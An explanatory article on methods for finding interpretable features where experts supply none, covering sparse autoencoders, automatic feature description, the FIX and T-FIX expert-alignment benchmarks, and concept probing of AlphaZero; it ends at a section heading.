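# Discovering interpretable features where no expert-crafted features exist

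## What interpretable features are and why experts often cannot supply them

In machine learning, a feature is a number computed from an input and used to describe it, such as a patient's age or the brightness of one pixel in a photograph. A concept is a quality that an input may have and that people can grasp from a description or examples, such as "has striped wings" for a picture of a bird. A feature is interpretable when its values track the presence of one concept. Many methods for explaining a model's decisions assume that the features are already interpretable. They list which features mattered and by how much, which helps only users who understand those features. In many domains nobody has supplied features that people understand, so researchers have looked for ways to learn them from data or find them inside trained models.

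How easily people can interpret a linear model depends on its features. For example, doctors can estimate the risk that a patient will die or have an unplanned readmission within 30 days of discharge by adding up points for four features: the length of the stay, whether the admission was an emergency, a standard index of the patient's other illnesses, and the number of emergency-department visits in the previous six months. A patient who stayed five days (4 points) after an emergency admission (3 points), with an illness index of 1 (1 point) and two earlier emergency visits (2 points), scores 10 out of a possible 19, which corresponds to a risk of about 12 per cent. Anyone can see how the score was calculated, and a nurse who knows that one of the emergency visits was for a sprained ankle can discount it.

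A linear model is harder to interpret when its input is an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, instead of the four features. Each of the 21,799 recordings in PTB-XL, a public collection, lasts ten seconds, and *ECG-image-database* gives the sampling rate as 500 samples per second. A single lead (one of the 12 views of the heart in each recording) therefore has 5,000 voltages. A linear model over those voltages is still a weighted sum, and anyone can inspect its weights. But weight number 3,117 applies to the voltage at 6.234 seconds, and whether that instant falls in a heartbeat or in the pause between two beats depends on when the recording started, so no cardiologist could say whether the weight is sensible.

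Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Need for Interpretable Features* that models are only as interpretable as their features. They drew this lesson from building tools for specialists in five fields. In one of these, child welfare, screeners used a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. The score came from a linear regression over more than 400 features, all made by people and written in English, so the features were interpretable by the usual standard. Yet they caused most of the screeners' confusion and distrust. Some were awkwardly worded ("role of child is sibling is FALSE"). Others made no sense as evidence. For example, one expert could not imagine why missing birth dates for two parents should lower the estimated risk to a child.

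Zytek and colleagues therefore divided "interpretable" into separate properties. Developers care mostly about the first three in the table, and people who must act on a prediction care about the next three. The last four can matter to both groups.

| Property | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | It correlates with the outcome | Horsepower, for a car's top speed |
| Model-compatible | The model accepts it without error | Colour, once split into yes/no columns |
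| Model-ready | It has the exact form used in training | Horsepower rescaled to a standard range |
| Readable | Its name uses words or codes the user knows | "Age", not "x12" |
| Human-worded | Its name is how the user would put it | "Gender: male", not "gender is male: true" |
| Understandable | It refers to a real quantity the user can reason about | Age, but perhaps not the logarithm of humidity |
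| Meaningful | The user has reason to think it bears on the outcome | Horsepower, but not missing birth dates |
| Abstract concept | It combines measurements into an idea from the user's field | "Participation" in an online course |
| Trackable | The user can trace it to the raw data | Mean heart rate, shown beside the original trace |
| Simulatable | The user could recompute it | "Total miles travelled per year", not "yearly miles travelled" |

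A feature can have some of these properties and lack others. Rescaling horsepower prepares it for the model but makes it harder for a driver to interpret. An engineered feature called "x12" may predict very well but have none of the properties that a person needs. Different users also need different features. Security analysts looking for infected computers, for example, found the relevant lines of the raw network logs more useful than summary features computed from those logs.

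The taxonomy covers tabular data, which Zytek and colleagues thought neglected because most of the concrete work on interpretable features dealt with images and text. Of the 106 papers they reviewed that mentioned interpretable features, only 30 offered any definition, and one measured interpretability by asking users. Papers also differ on what "feature" means. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) reserves the word for meaningful quantities, such as annual income but not a pixel. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use it for any number that represents an input and treat interpretability as a separate property that a feature may lack. The broader definition is more useful when the search begins with numbers that nobody can interpret.

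### Three ways of lacking features

In some domains, nobody has built features. A language model turns each token of text (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers at every layer, and no profession has worked with these lists, so there is no established vocabulary for them. Naming the numbers one at a time doesn't help much either because, as Peng and colleagues recount, single units in language models tend to be polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts.

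In other cases, experts recognize the right features when they see them but cannot write them down. *The FIX Benchmark* (Jin, Havaldar and colleagues, 2024) gives surgery as an example. Surgeons discuss where it is safe to cut in terms of organs and other anatomical structures, but a model that reads video of an operation receives pixels, and a single pixel is too small to mean anything on its own. The surgeon's features are groups of pixels. Experts often have a sense of which pixels belong together, but that sense is hard to turn into a formula, and paying trained people to outline every structure by hand is slow and expensive.

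Even in fields where experts have devised many features, those features can still leave out information a model can use. In electrocardiography, cardiologists and engineers have been devising features for about a hundred years, including the heights of the waves, the intervals between them and the areas under them. Strodthoff, Mehari and colleagues (2023), in *PTB-XL+, a comprehensive electrocardiographic feature dataset*, extracted such features with two leading commercial programs and one open-source program. They trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, to assign diagnostic labels from the features, and compared them with a neural network given the raw signal. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random recording with a given label above a random one without it (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Averaged over all 71 labels,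 the network reached 0.925 and the best feature-based model 0.875. The gap was wider on the 19 labels that concern the form of the signal, at 0.896 against 0.803.

The raw signal probably holds something that a century of feature-making missed, though the experiment does not isolate this, because the two sides differed in the type of model as well as in the input. The expert features scored higher in one case, the 12 labels for heart rhythm, where features from the open-source program reached 0.964 and the network reached 0.957. Strodthoff and colleagues also point to an earlier comparison in which the two approaches performed about equally across several diagnostic categories. The performance gap does not show what the missing features are. People can interpret expert features, which can also reduce computation. But Deiana, Tran and colleagues (2021) write in *Applications and Techniques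 for Fast Machine Learning in Science* that a model built on them must "rely entirely on the informativeness" of the features it receives.

### Methods that need the concept's name first

Feature discovery mostly starts from numbers that a trained network has computed. Activations are the numbers that a network computes at one of its layers for a given input. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained network produces to represent a whole input, such as a text or an image. For example, Movva, Peng and colleagues used a commercial embedding model that turns any text into 1,536 numbers in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. Such lists often carry a great deal of information about what the input means, but nobody can read it directly.

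A probe is a simple model trained on labelled examples to detect one concept in a network's activations. To probe for sentiment, a researcher labels texts as positive or negative and runs them through the network to collect the activations x for each text. The researcher then fits a weight for each number in x, and an offset b, so that w·x + b (the weighted sum of those numbers, plus the offset) is high for positive texts and low for negative ones. If the probe also classifies new texts correctly, the activations contain information about sentiment in an easily readable form.

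A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of named concepts and then makes its decision from those predictions alone, so a user can see which concepts each decision depends on. To identify a bird's species, for example, it might first predict the colour of the wing and the shape of the beak. Domain experts chose the concepts in the original design, and language models propose them in some later versions.

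Both methods need the concept's name in advance because training compares the model's output with the right answer. There is no right answer for "wing colour" until somebody has decided to record it and has labelled examples, or has had a language model label them. A failed probe shows only that this probe could not find this concept, and even a successful probe gives no information about concepts that nobody thought to test. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) ran into this limit in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, where they used probes for 61 yes-or-no tasks to judge a method of feature discovery. They observed that the test took little compute but relied on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

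Peng and colleagues base their account of the field on the difference between known and unknown concepts. A concept is known if the researcher can name it before the analysis, and unknown if the task is to find it. An unknown concept can still be a familiar one. For example, everybody understands surprise, but a researcher studying why people click on headlines may not have guessed that surprise is one of the reasons.

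### How a sparse autoencoder works

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the most widely used tool for finding unknown concepts in activations and embeddings, though researchers disagree about how well it works when the concept is known in advance. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a hidden layer. In the classic version, the hidden layer is narrower than the input, which forces the network to compress. An SAE's hidden layer is usually much wider than its input, but only a few hidden units can be nonzero for any one input. Peng and colleagues explain this design by pointing out that a large collection of texts touches on a huge number of concepts, while a single sentence touches on few.

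The approach also rests on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has numbers in a layer by giving each concept a direction, a particular pattern across all the numbers. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an activation as a weighted sum of directions, where the set of possible directions is far larger than the number of values in the activation and nearly all the weights are zero. If this is right, single units look polysemantic because each one contributes to many directions, and the task is to recover those directions. An SAE attempts this in four steps.

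1. The encoder takes the activation x, a list of n numbers, and computes a longer list z of m numbers: z = ReLU(E(x − a) + b). Here E is a table of learned weights, a and b are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero.
2. The decoder rebuilds the activation from z: r = Dz + a. Each column of the table D is one direction, and the m columns together form the dictionary. The reconstruction r is thus a sum of dictionary directions, each multiplied by its strength in z, plus the offset a.
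3. The reconstruction loss, ‖x − r‖², measures the squared distance between the original and the copy. Training adjusts E, D, a and b to make it small.
4. A further constraint keeps z sparse. Without one, a network with more hidden units than inputs could copy its input perfectly in endless ways, almost all of them meaningless.

There are two common ways to impose sparsity. The older one adds an L1 penalty to the loss, which becomes ‖x − r‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of all the strengths in z and λ sets how heavily that sum counts. Every active direction adds to the loss, so training favours explanations that keep the total strength low. The newer one, TopK, has no penalty. Instead, the encoder keeps the k largest values in z and sets the rest to zero. Gao and colleagues preferred TopK because a researcher can set the number of active directions directly rather than search for a λ that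 produces it.

A dictionary of three directions for activations of two numbers is small enough to work by hand. Let the directions be d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), each of length one, and suppose for the sake of illustration that they stand for French, cookery and computer code. Set the offsets to zero, let the encoder multiply the activation by each direction in turn, and use TopK with k = 1. The activation x = (1.2, 1.6) gives:

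- for d₁, 1.2 × 1 + 1.6 × 0 = 1.2
- for d₂, 1.2 × 0 + 1.6 × 1 = 1.6
- for d₃, 1.2 × 0.6 + 1.6 × 0.8 = 2.0

TopK keeps the 2.0 and discards the others, so z = (0, 0, 2). The decoder returns 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), an exact copy of the activation, which therefore means "code, at strength 2". By the same arithmetic, the activation (3, 0) gives 3, 0 and 1.8, and means "French, at strength 3". Looking at the two raw numbers separately would be misleading because the first is polysemantic, meaning it is above zero for both French and code.

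The example also shows that the method assumes the simplest combination of features is usually the true one. The activation (1.2, 1.6) equals 2d₃, which would make the text code, but it also equals 1.2d₁ + 1.6d₂, which would make it a French recipe. Reconstruction error is zero for both, but sparsity favors code. TopK with k = 1 allows only one direction, and an L1 penalty with λ = 0.1 is 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.20 for code and 0.1 × 2.8 = 0.28 for a French recipe. If the text was really a French recipe, the SAE is wrong, so the quality of its dictionary depends on that assumption.

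The L1 penalty also makes active directions look weaker than they are. With λ = 0.1, the total loss for the code direction at strength z is (2 − z)² + 0.1z, which is smallest at z = 1.95 instead of the correct value of 2. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) notes that this shrinkage makes the reported strengths systematically too low. TopK avoids the shrinkage, but directions that never reach the top k receive no training signal and stay inactive, or "dead". Dead directions are a problem in large SAEs of either kind. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 per cent of a dictionary could die without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7 per cent in their largest SAE by starting the encoder as a mirror image of the decoder and adding a loss that trains dead directions to account for some of the leftover error. That SAE had 16 million directions and was trained on activations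 from OpenAI's GPT-4.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) stressed that the method needs only unlabelled activations, which is why it suits domains without an expert vocabulary. However, the directions in the resulting dictionary have no names. Each direction, together with how strongly it is active on each input, is an SAE feature, and nothing in the training guarantees that an SAE feature corresponds to a concept. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could give every input its own direction and reconstruct everything perfectly, yet have no interesting structure. Someone therefore has to inspect the features to find out whether they mean anything.

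### Naming a feature and testing the name

Researchers can interpret a few dozen features by hand, but for millions they use automatic interpretation, in which a language model describes each feature from inputs that activate it and, in some pipelines, inputs that do not. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open-source pipeline for this in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran 10 million tokens of text through a model and its SAE and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they showed a second language model 40 active snippets of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and asked for a short description. One feature was active in snippets about returning to a level, circling back and being forced to retreat, and the second model described it as words for directional movement or change, often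 a return or reversal. The researchers estimated the cost at 200 dollars per million features.

The choice of snippets affects the description. Paulo and colleagues found that a model shown only the strongest examples tends to write a specific description that fits those examples but misses the rest of the feature's range. Examples spread evenly over all strengths can lead to a description too broad to be informative. Some features have no simple description in terms of their inputs. One was active on texts with no simple pattern in common, but it made the model under study produce words related to reputation, so it was simpler to describe the feature by that effect.

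A fluent description of a feature can be wrong, so it needs a test. Fidelity is how well the description predicts when the feature is active on inputs that were not used to write it. Movva and colleagues define its two components, recall and precision. Recall (R) is the share of inputs activating the feature that have the described concept. Precision (P) is the share of inputs with the described concept that activate the feature. Researchers often combine them in the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are high.

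Gao and colleagues give an example that shows why both matter. A feature was active at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the description "stop" scored highly. Suppose that 100 texts in a sample activate such a feature and 400 contain the word "stop", including those 100. Recall is perfect, but precision is 0.25 and F1 is 0.4, a poor result. A tester who instead compares the 100 active texts with 100 random ones, perhaps two of which contain "stop", will compute a precision of 100/102, or 0.98, and conclude that the description is nearly flawless. The difficulty of the test therefore depends on which texts are used for comparison. Movva and colleagues used texts that activated the feature weakly. They had a language model judge whether the concept was present in 100 strongly and 100 weakly activating texts, and took the F1 score as the fidelity.

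Other scores are based on different predictions. In simulation, the oldest, a language model reads the description and predicts the strength of the feature on every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true strengths. In detection, the model predicts only whether a whole snippet activates the feature. In fuzzing, certain tokens in a snippet are marked, and the model judges whether the marks are in the right places. Paulo and colleagues argue for yes-or-no tests like these because an SAE feature is inactive on more than 99.99 per cent of text, so most of the task is telling whether the feature is active. A description that names the right word but the wrong context can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection, so the two scores together are more informative than either alone.

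Some published scores test a description on the same inputs it was written from. In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), a Google model predicted activations on the sequences it had used to write the descriptions, so the correlations may overstate how well the descriptions fit new inputs. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* points out that the usual procedure also mixes up the clarity of a feature with the skill of the model describing it, so a good feature can score poorly, even on new inputs, because its description is bad.

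A feature's score also depends partly on chance. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated the scoring while changing one choice at a time: the body of text, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the descriptions or the wording of the description. For simulation scores on a small language model, the random draw accounted for 59 per cent of the variance and the design of the SAE for less than 7 per cent. Averages over many features were fairly stable, with mean detection scores between 0.655 and 0.688 across four bodies of text, but scores for single features were not. On simulation and detection, the ten best-scoring features from one random draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as two lists picked at random would. It is therefore safer to score a feature on several samples before relying on it.

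## Features that experts recognise but cannot write down, in cosmology and medicine

A surgeon can see at once whether an outline on a screen follows the gallbladder, even without a formula for identifying it. Jin and colleagues built the FIX benchmark (Features Interpretable to eXperts) around this ability. They worked with cosmologists, psychologists and surgeons to define what makes a group of pixels, words or measurements meaningful in each field. They then turned these criteria into scoring rules and tested whether existing software finds such groups on its own. The benchmark appeared in 2024, and a peer-reviewed version followed in 2025.

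Gallbladder removal shows why the features experts recognise are hard to write down as rules. Before making any irreversible cut, surgeons look for the "critical view of safety", in which they can identify the structures around the gallbladder. Visual misperception causes 97 per cent of bile duct injuries. Inflammation and obstructing tissue often obscure the view, so a rule about colour or position that fits one patient may fail on the next. Similarly, astronomers can tell little about what an object is from its brightness on one night, so they look for periods when it steadily brightens or fades.

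### How the score works

An input x consists of d low-level values, such as pixels, words or time steps. FIX represents a candidate feature as a group of these values. It writes the group as a mask g, a list of d zeros and ones with a 1 for every value in the group. A method receives x and returns a set of masks, which may overlap and don't need names. FIX then computes the score in three steps.

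1. A function called ExpertAlign rates each group from 0 to 1. If experts have outlined the right regions, the rating is the group's best overlap with any of them, where overlap means the number of pixels the two share divided by the number that either contains.
2. Each low-level value receives the average rating of the groups that contain it, or 0 if no group does.
3. The FIXScore is the average over all d values.

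Suppose the liver fills pixels 1 to 6 of a ten-pixel image and the gallbladder fills pixels 7 to 10, and a method proposes two groups, pixels 1 to 5 and pixels 5 to 9.

- The group 1–5 shares five pixels with the liver, out of six that either contains, so its rating is 5/6, or 0.83.
- The group 5–9 shares three pixels with the gallbladder, out of six, so its rating is 0.5. Its overlap with the liver is only 2/9.
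- Pixels 1 to 4 therefore receive 0.83 each, pixel 5 receives the average of 0.83 and 0.5, which is 0.67, pixels 6 to 9 receive 0.5 each, and pixel 10 receives 0.

The total is 6.0, and the FIXScore is 0.60. Returning the two organs exactly would score 1.

Averaging over pixels stops a method from skipping the difficult parts of an image, and a method gains little by repeating a group. Submitting the group 1–5 twice would raise the score only to 0.606. But averaging weights each structure by its size, so a small structure adds little to the score however much it matters to the surgeon. A method can also score well without finding any structure, because a single group containing all ten pixels overlaps with the liver by 6/10 and so also scores 0.60.

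### What the experts asked for

Only two of the six datasets, surgery and chest X-rays, have explicit annotations, according to the benchmark creators' blog, DebugML. The surgical set contains 1,015 video frames on which surgeons marked the liver, the gallbladder and the hepatocystic triangle, an area next to the gallbladder. For the X-rays, Jin and colleagues found no collection with both diagnoses and anatomical outlines, so they had a pretrained model outline 14 structures, such as the heart and the left lung. Comparing features with the X-ray annotations therefore measures their agreement with another model's output.

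The other four datasets have no outlines to compare with, and the expert's criterion is a formula that rates any group directly.

The mass maps are simulated images, 66 pixels square, of how matter is spread through the universe. The task is to estimate Ωm, the share of the universe's energy density that is matter, and σ8, which describes how unevenly the matter is distributed. Cosmologists already speak of voids (large regions of low density) and clusters (small dense spots). The formula counts a pixel as void if its value is below zero and as cluster if it is more than three standard deviations above zero. A group's rating is its ratio (the share of its pixels that are void or cluster) multiplied by its purity (how far one of the two kinds dominates). In one published example, 71.0 per cent of a group's pixels are void and 0.8 per cent are cluster, which gives a ratio of 0.719, a purity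 of 0.954 and a rating of 0.686. The article gives the purity of an even mixture as 0, but the formula gives 0.5, and the published ratings follow the formula. Impurity therefore lowers a group's rating by at most half.

The supernova data imitate the records a telescope survey will make of an object's brightness over time through seven colour filters. The task is to tell 14 kinds of object apart. Astrophysicists wanted the features to be periods in which brightness changes along a straight line. To rate a period, the formula fits a line to the points in each filter and calculates the share of points that lie close to it, given their measurement error. It multiplies that by the share of time steps with any data, because gaps provide no evidence. The rating is the highest result from any filter.

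The politeness data consist of remarks by Wikipedia editors in four languages. The criterion for these data comes from word lists that earlier researchers compiled for categories such as apologies and gratitude. A group of words scores highly if its words' embeddings are, on average, close to the centre of one category. The criterion for the emotion data, which come from Reddit, is based on a psychological model that arranges feelings by how pleasant and how intense they are.

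### How automatic methods scored

Jin and colleagues tested standard ways of dividing up each kind of data. For images, these included Quickshift, which joins similar neighbouring pixels; Watershed, which treats the image as a landscape and simulates flooding it; and the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large model that outlines objects. On every kind of data, they also ran clustering, which merges similar pieces, and Archipelago, which looks for pieces that interact in a model's prediction. As baselines, they put everything into one group or chose groups at random. Scores are comparable only within a row.

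| Dataset | One group | Random groups | Best method specific to the data type | Clustering | Archipelago |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder surgery | 0.465 | 0.108 | 0.364 (SAM) | 0.284 | 0.327 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.215 | 0.043 | 0.342 (Quickshift) | 0.263 | 0.215 |
| Mass maps | 0.548 | 0.551 | 0.559 (Watershed) | 0.552 | 0.554 |
| Supernovae | 0.015 | 0.036 | 0.056 (equal time slices) | 0.262 | 0.257 |
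| Politeness | 0.607 | 0.648 | 0.685 (single words) | 0.668 | 0.677 |
| Emotion | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.118 (single words) | 0.091 | 0.053 |

The supernova result is the clearest success. Clustering scored 0.262, about seven times as high as random groups and nearly five times as high as the best equal slices, but still far from 1. On chest X-rays, Quickshift and SAM clearly beat both baselines.

On surgery, no method beat the single group that contains the whole image, which scored 0.465. As in the ten-pixel example, the score of such a group is the share of the image that the largest expert region fills, so this region takes up nearly half of the average frame. The overlap measure also gives low scores to groups that are correct but too small. A patch entirely inside the liver that covers a tenth of it scores only 0.1. This probably helps explain why a grid of square patches scored 0.033, well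 below random groups. CRAFT, a method designed to find concepts in images, scored even lower, at 0.028.

The methods score almost the same on the mass maps. Jin and colleagues suggest that this is because the maps are unlike natural images and because voids and clusters do not cover them completely. Another reason is that, under the formula, nearly any group counts as a fairly pure void. In the seven Quickshift groups that they show, void pixels make up between 65 and 86 per cent and cluster pixels less than 5 per cent.

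Single words ranked first on both text datasets. For politeness, the formula guarantees this result whenever groups do not overlap, because a group's rating is the best match for its words taken together, which can never exceed the average of each word's own best match. We therefore cannot tell from the politeness dataset whether single words are the right unit or whether a phrase means more to a psychologist than its separate words do.

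Jin and colleagues conclude that existing methods agree poorly with experts and that the field needs new ones. The low scores support this conclusion on most datasets, but for surgery, mass maps and politeness, changing how methods are scored might be as useful as developing a better method.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023), by some of the same researchers, describes one of the newer methods, a network that learns to divide its input into groups as it learns the task. The network also shows how much each group contributed to a prediction. On mass maps, its groups matched voids and clusters better than those of other networks of this type. When the network used voids or clusters, it gave them more weight in predicting Ωm than σ8. Many voids accounted for an entire prediction, while most clusters contributed only part of one, which fits an earlier finding that voids matter most in maps with little noise.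 Cosmologists already knew about voids and clusters, but they could learn the relative weights from the model.

### Asking the expert during learning

FIX uses expert input once, when the scoring rule is written. An earlier study from Harvard, *Human-in-the-Loop Learning of Interpretable and Intuitive Representations*, instead involved an expert during training. Its medical example uses hospital records with 989 codes for diagnoses, prescriptions and procedures. Psychiatrists think in terms of conditions such as anxiety, and listing every code for a condition by hand is slow.

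In the Harvard method, a concept is a list of codes with a threshold. For example, a patient has "insomnia" if the codes on the insomnia list occur often enough in the record. A logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, makes the prediction from the concepts alone. The model is thus a concept bottleneck whose concepts the user can read as lists.

1. The user starts each concept with one code, such as "generalized anxiety".
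2. The system estimates how much each untried code would improve the prediction if it joined the list, and keeps the most useful candidates.
3. Among these it picks the code that the user is most likely to accept, judging by how often it occurs in the same records as codes the user has already accepted or rejected.
4. The user accepts or rejects the code, and the system updates the model and its estimate of the user's taste.

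The researchers first ran simulations in which a computer accepted any proposed code that was on a hidden list they had prepared with a psychiatrist. The task was to predict which of 9,802 patients with depression would receive an antipsychotic drug within a year of their first antidepressant. After ten proposals per concept, the learned lists were right about whether a patient had a concept 81 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for the best competing interactive method. In a similar test on restaurant reviews, with concepts such as "positive food texture", the figures were 81 and 74 per cent.

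The method saved less effort than these numbers suggest. Four or five correct codes picked at random for each concept predicted about as well as one starting code followed by ten rounds of questions. The method was also less accurate than a random forest on the raw codes. It predicted prescriptions correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the random forest and 50 per cent for guessing. The gap was much wider for restaurant ratings, at 76 against 94 per cent.

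The researchers then watched one practising psychiatrist use the system over a video call. Most decisions were "almost instantaneous because it fits a mental model". After the psychiatrist accepted one benzodiazepine for anxiety, the system proposed another. It also proposed a skin discoloration code for insomnia, which the psychiatrist tolerated as exploration. The hard cases were codes associated with a concept but not clearly part of it, such as group psychotherapy for anxiety or type II diabetes for overweight. Diabetes ended up on the final list for overweight. The psychiatrist knew what "overweight" meant, but worked out its boundary only when a borderline code came up.

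### Explanations in words

Language models explain their answers in sentences, so there is no mask to compare with an outline. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, Jin and colleagues, 2025) therefore extends the benchmark to written explanations. *T-FIX* has seven tasks with 100 examples each, including predicting sepsis and cardiac arrest. For each task, an OpenAI model searched the literature for criteria that specialists use, and an expert then removed some, added others and made corrections.

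To score an explanation, a language model splits it into single claims and discards those that the input does not support or that do not help explain the answer. In the first version, the model matched each remaining claim to one criterion and judged the match complete (1 point), partial (0.5) or absent (0). The score was the average over all claims, with discarded claims counted as zero. For example, if the criterion is that patients over 65 are at greater risk of sepsis, "At risk because they are 72" is a complete match. "At risk because they are 37" contradicts the criterion but may still get half a point as a partial match because it mentions age.

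The experts objected to judging claims one by one. One standard sign of sepsis, for example, requires at least two symptoms from a list, and an explanation may mention them in separate sentences. The current version therefore groups all the claims relevant to each criterion and scores them together. A claim that belongs to several groups gets the highest of their scores, whereas FIX averages them. Havaldar and colleagues prove that taking the maximum is the only rule that meets four conditions, including that one complete match earns full credit and that adding a weaker match never lowers the score.

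Across six models released in 2025, the score had almost no significant correlation with the accuracy of the answer. With 100 examples per task, the test would detect a true correlation of 0.3 about 86 per cent of the time, but one of 0.2 only about half the time, so a weak correlation remains possible. Fluency in the experts' vocabulary is evidently a poor guide to whether a model has read a mass map correctly. Three different scoring models all rated the explanations of GPT-5.2 Pro above those of Claude Opus 4.5, but GPT's squared error on the maps was larger, at 0.060 compared with 0.035 for Claude.

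The score also depends on which model does the scoring. Havaldar and colleagues call the rankings largely consistent, but for surgery one scoring model ranked GPT-5.2 Pro first of the six and another ranked it last. Pairs of doctoral students coached by the experts also checked the first version's scores. They judged 92 per cent of the scores correct on average, but their agreement with each other was only moderate after correcting for chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.41, where 1 is perfect).

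### Features that experts have not noticed, or disagree about

The FIXScore does not measure whether a group helps to predict anything. Suppose that pixels 5 to 8 in the ten-pixel image, a strip across the border between the two organs, predicted every complication. The strip would rate 0.33, because its best overlap is with the gallbladder. A method that found it would score worse than one that returned the whole image, even though surgeons might consider the strip a discovery. Features that experts did not know, such as those researchers have sought inside a chess program, need a different test.

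The criteria leave out some things that experts know. For mass maps, FIX covers only voids and clusters. T-FIX's list for the same maps also includes filaments, the strands of matter between clusters. A group of medium-density pixels that traced a filament would have scored zero in FIX.

Asking experts during learning has a similar limit, and the Harvard simulations suggest how large it is. When the system added every code it proposed without asking, accuracy rose from 60 to 65 per cent for prescriptions and from 76 to 85 per cent for restaurants. However, the lists' match with the intended concepts fell by 18 percentage points for the patients and 5 for the restaurants. The rejected items therefore carried useful information, but the method could not use it because the user had fixed the set of concepts at the start.

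Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria may miss some kinds of expert feature. Partly for this reason, they ask that the score be used only to evaluate methods, not to train them. Methods should learn from the task itself, so that they can still find features the criteria don't cover.

On disagreement, they reply that the features they chose are generally uncontroversial, and they leave conflicting opinions to future work. Such conflicts soon arose with T-FIX. Its first version used one expert per field. Havaldar and colleagues concede that several would have been better, but argue that the literature search reduced the dependence on one person's view. In interviews about the results, experts objected that one cardiac arrest criterion treated 30 as an advanced age, and that one of the landmarks listed for surgery, a lymph node near the gallbladder, is not visible in every patient.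 On sepsis, they accepted the criteria but said that doctors apply them more flexibly than any fixed scoring system allows.

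## Chess concepts found inside AlphaZero

Chess is a good place to look for features that experts have never noticed. People have recorded what they know about the game for centuries, and programs now play it far better than any human. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. If it uses concepts that people lack, its activations should contain traces of them.

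AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the game's result. The search plays out many continuations and uses the network's estimates to decide which to explore further. The main body of the network has 20 layers, each of which produces 16,384 activations, 256 for every square of the board.

### Testing for concepts that people already had

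McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, started with known concepts. A probe needs labelled examples, and nobody could label 100,000 positions by hand for every idea in chess. The researchers instead got labels from Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. Version 8 evaluated positions with functions that programmers had written for concepts such as king safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). Each function gives a position a number, which a probe can learn to predict. The researchers added 116 functions of their own, including one that checks whether a player still has both bishops.

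"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" used positions from 100,000 human games to train a separate probe for each concept, at each layer, at many stages of AlphaZero's training. An L1 penalty kept most of each probe's weights at zero. The paper scored most probes by r², the share of the variation in a concept that the probe accounts for.

Probes could at least partly read many human concepts from AlphaZero's network. Once AlphaZero had trained for 64,000 steps, they predicted Stockfish's overall score with an r² above 0.75 after ten layers. For many concepts, accuracy stayed low until about step 32,000 of a million and then climbed quickly. In the trained network, accuracy rose over the early layers and levelled off around the tenth. Probes on the raw board or on an untrained network generally did worse, so training had made the information easier to read. The probes also failed on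 some concepts, a disproportionate number of which concerned pawns.

A probe can show that information is present without showing that the network uses it, so McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from human concepts. When they gave a simple model only the differences in piece counts, its weights settled near the standard piece values taught to beginners after AlphaZero had trained for 128,000 steps. Material mattered early in training, while king safety, threats and mobility gained weight later. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, saw much the same sequence when he compared games between versions of AlphaZero, before he had seen the other results. The version from step 16,000 misjudged material, and the version from step 32,000 beat it by exploiting this.

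The probes' mistakes also led McGrath and colleagues to something that was not on the human list of concepts. They looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall score was furthest off. In 12 of them the probe rated White higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 Black's queen could be captured. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore a capture in progress because its search will play the exchange out. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network probably has to look a little way ahead.

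### What the list left out

In the preprint of the same study, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) warn that a fixed set of concepts may miss others the network uses and biases the picture of the network towards those in the set. The levelling-off around layer ten makes this a practical worry, because the later layers either mostly select moves or compute features for which the researchers had no function.

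The researchers therefore tried non-negative matrix factorisation, which needs no labels. It treats the 256 activations for a square as a sum of a few recurring patterns, or factors, each with a weight of zero or more. Like a sparse autoencoder, it rebuilds activations from learned parts, but the researchers used only 36 factors per layer. They fitted the factors on 10,000 positions and coloured each square of a board by the weight of one factor, so that a person could look for a pattern.

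Some patterns were easy to recognise. One factor in the third layer counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square, which would help in working out exchanges. Others followed diagonal moves, and in the first layer these reached three squares at most, because each layer combines information only from neighbouring squares. There were 720 factors in all, and most of those in later layers remained unexplained. The method did not show which factors were worth studying for a chess player.

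Few other games have a library of hand-written evaluation functions. McGrath and colleagues mention research on Go programs that took concepts from people's written annotations. Annotations widen the list of concepts to anything players write about, but a player must have thought of the concept first. They also mention a study of AlphaZero in Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of a board, which tested both whether the network represented a concept and whether it used it. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), one study of Leela Zero, a superhuman Go network, used no concepts and only measured how the outputs of the network's layers diverged.

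### A direction that separates good lines from bad ones

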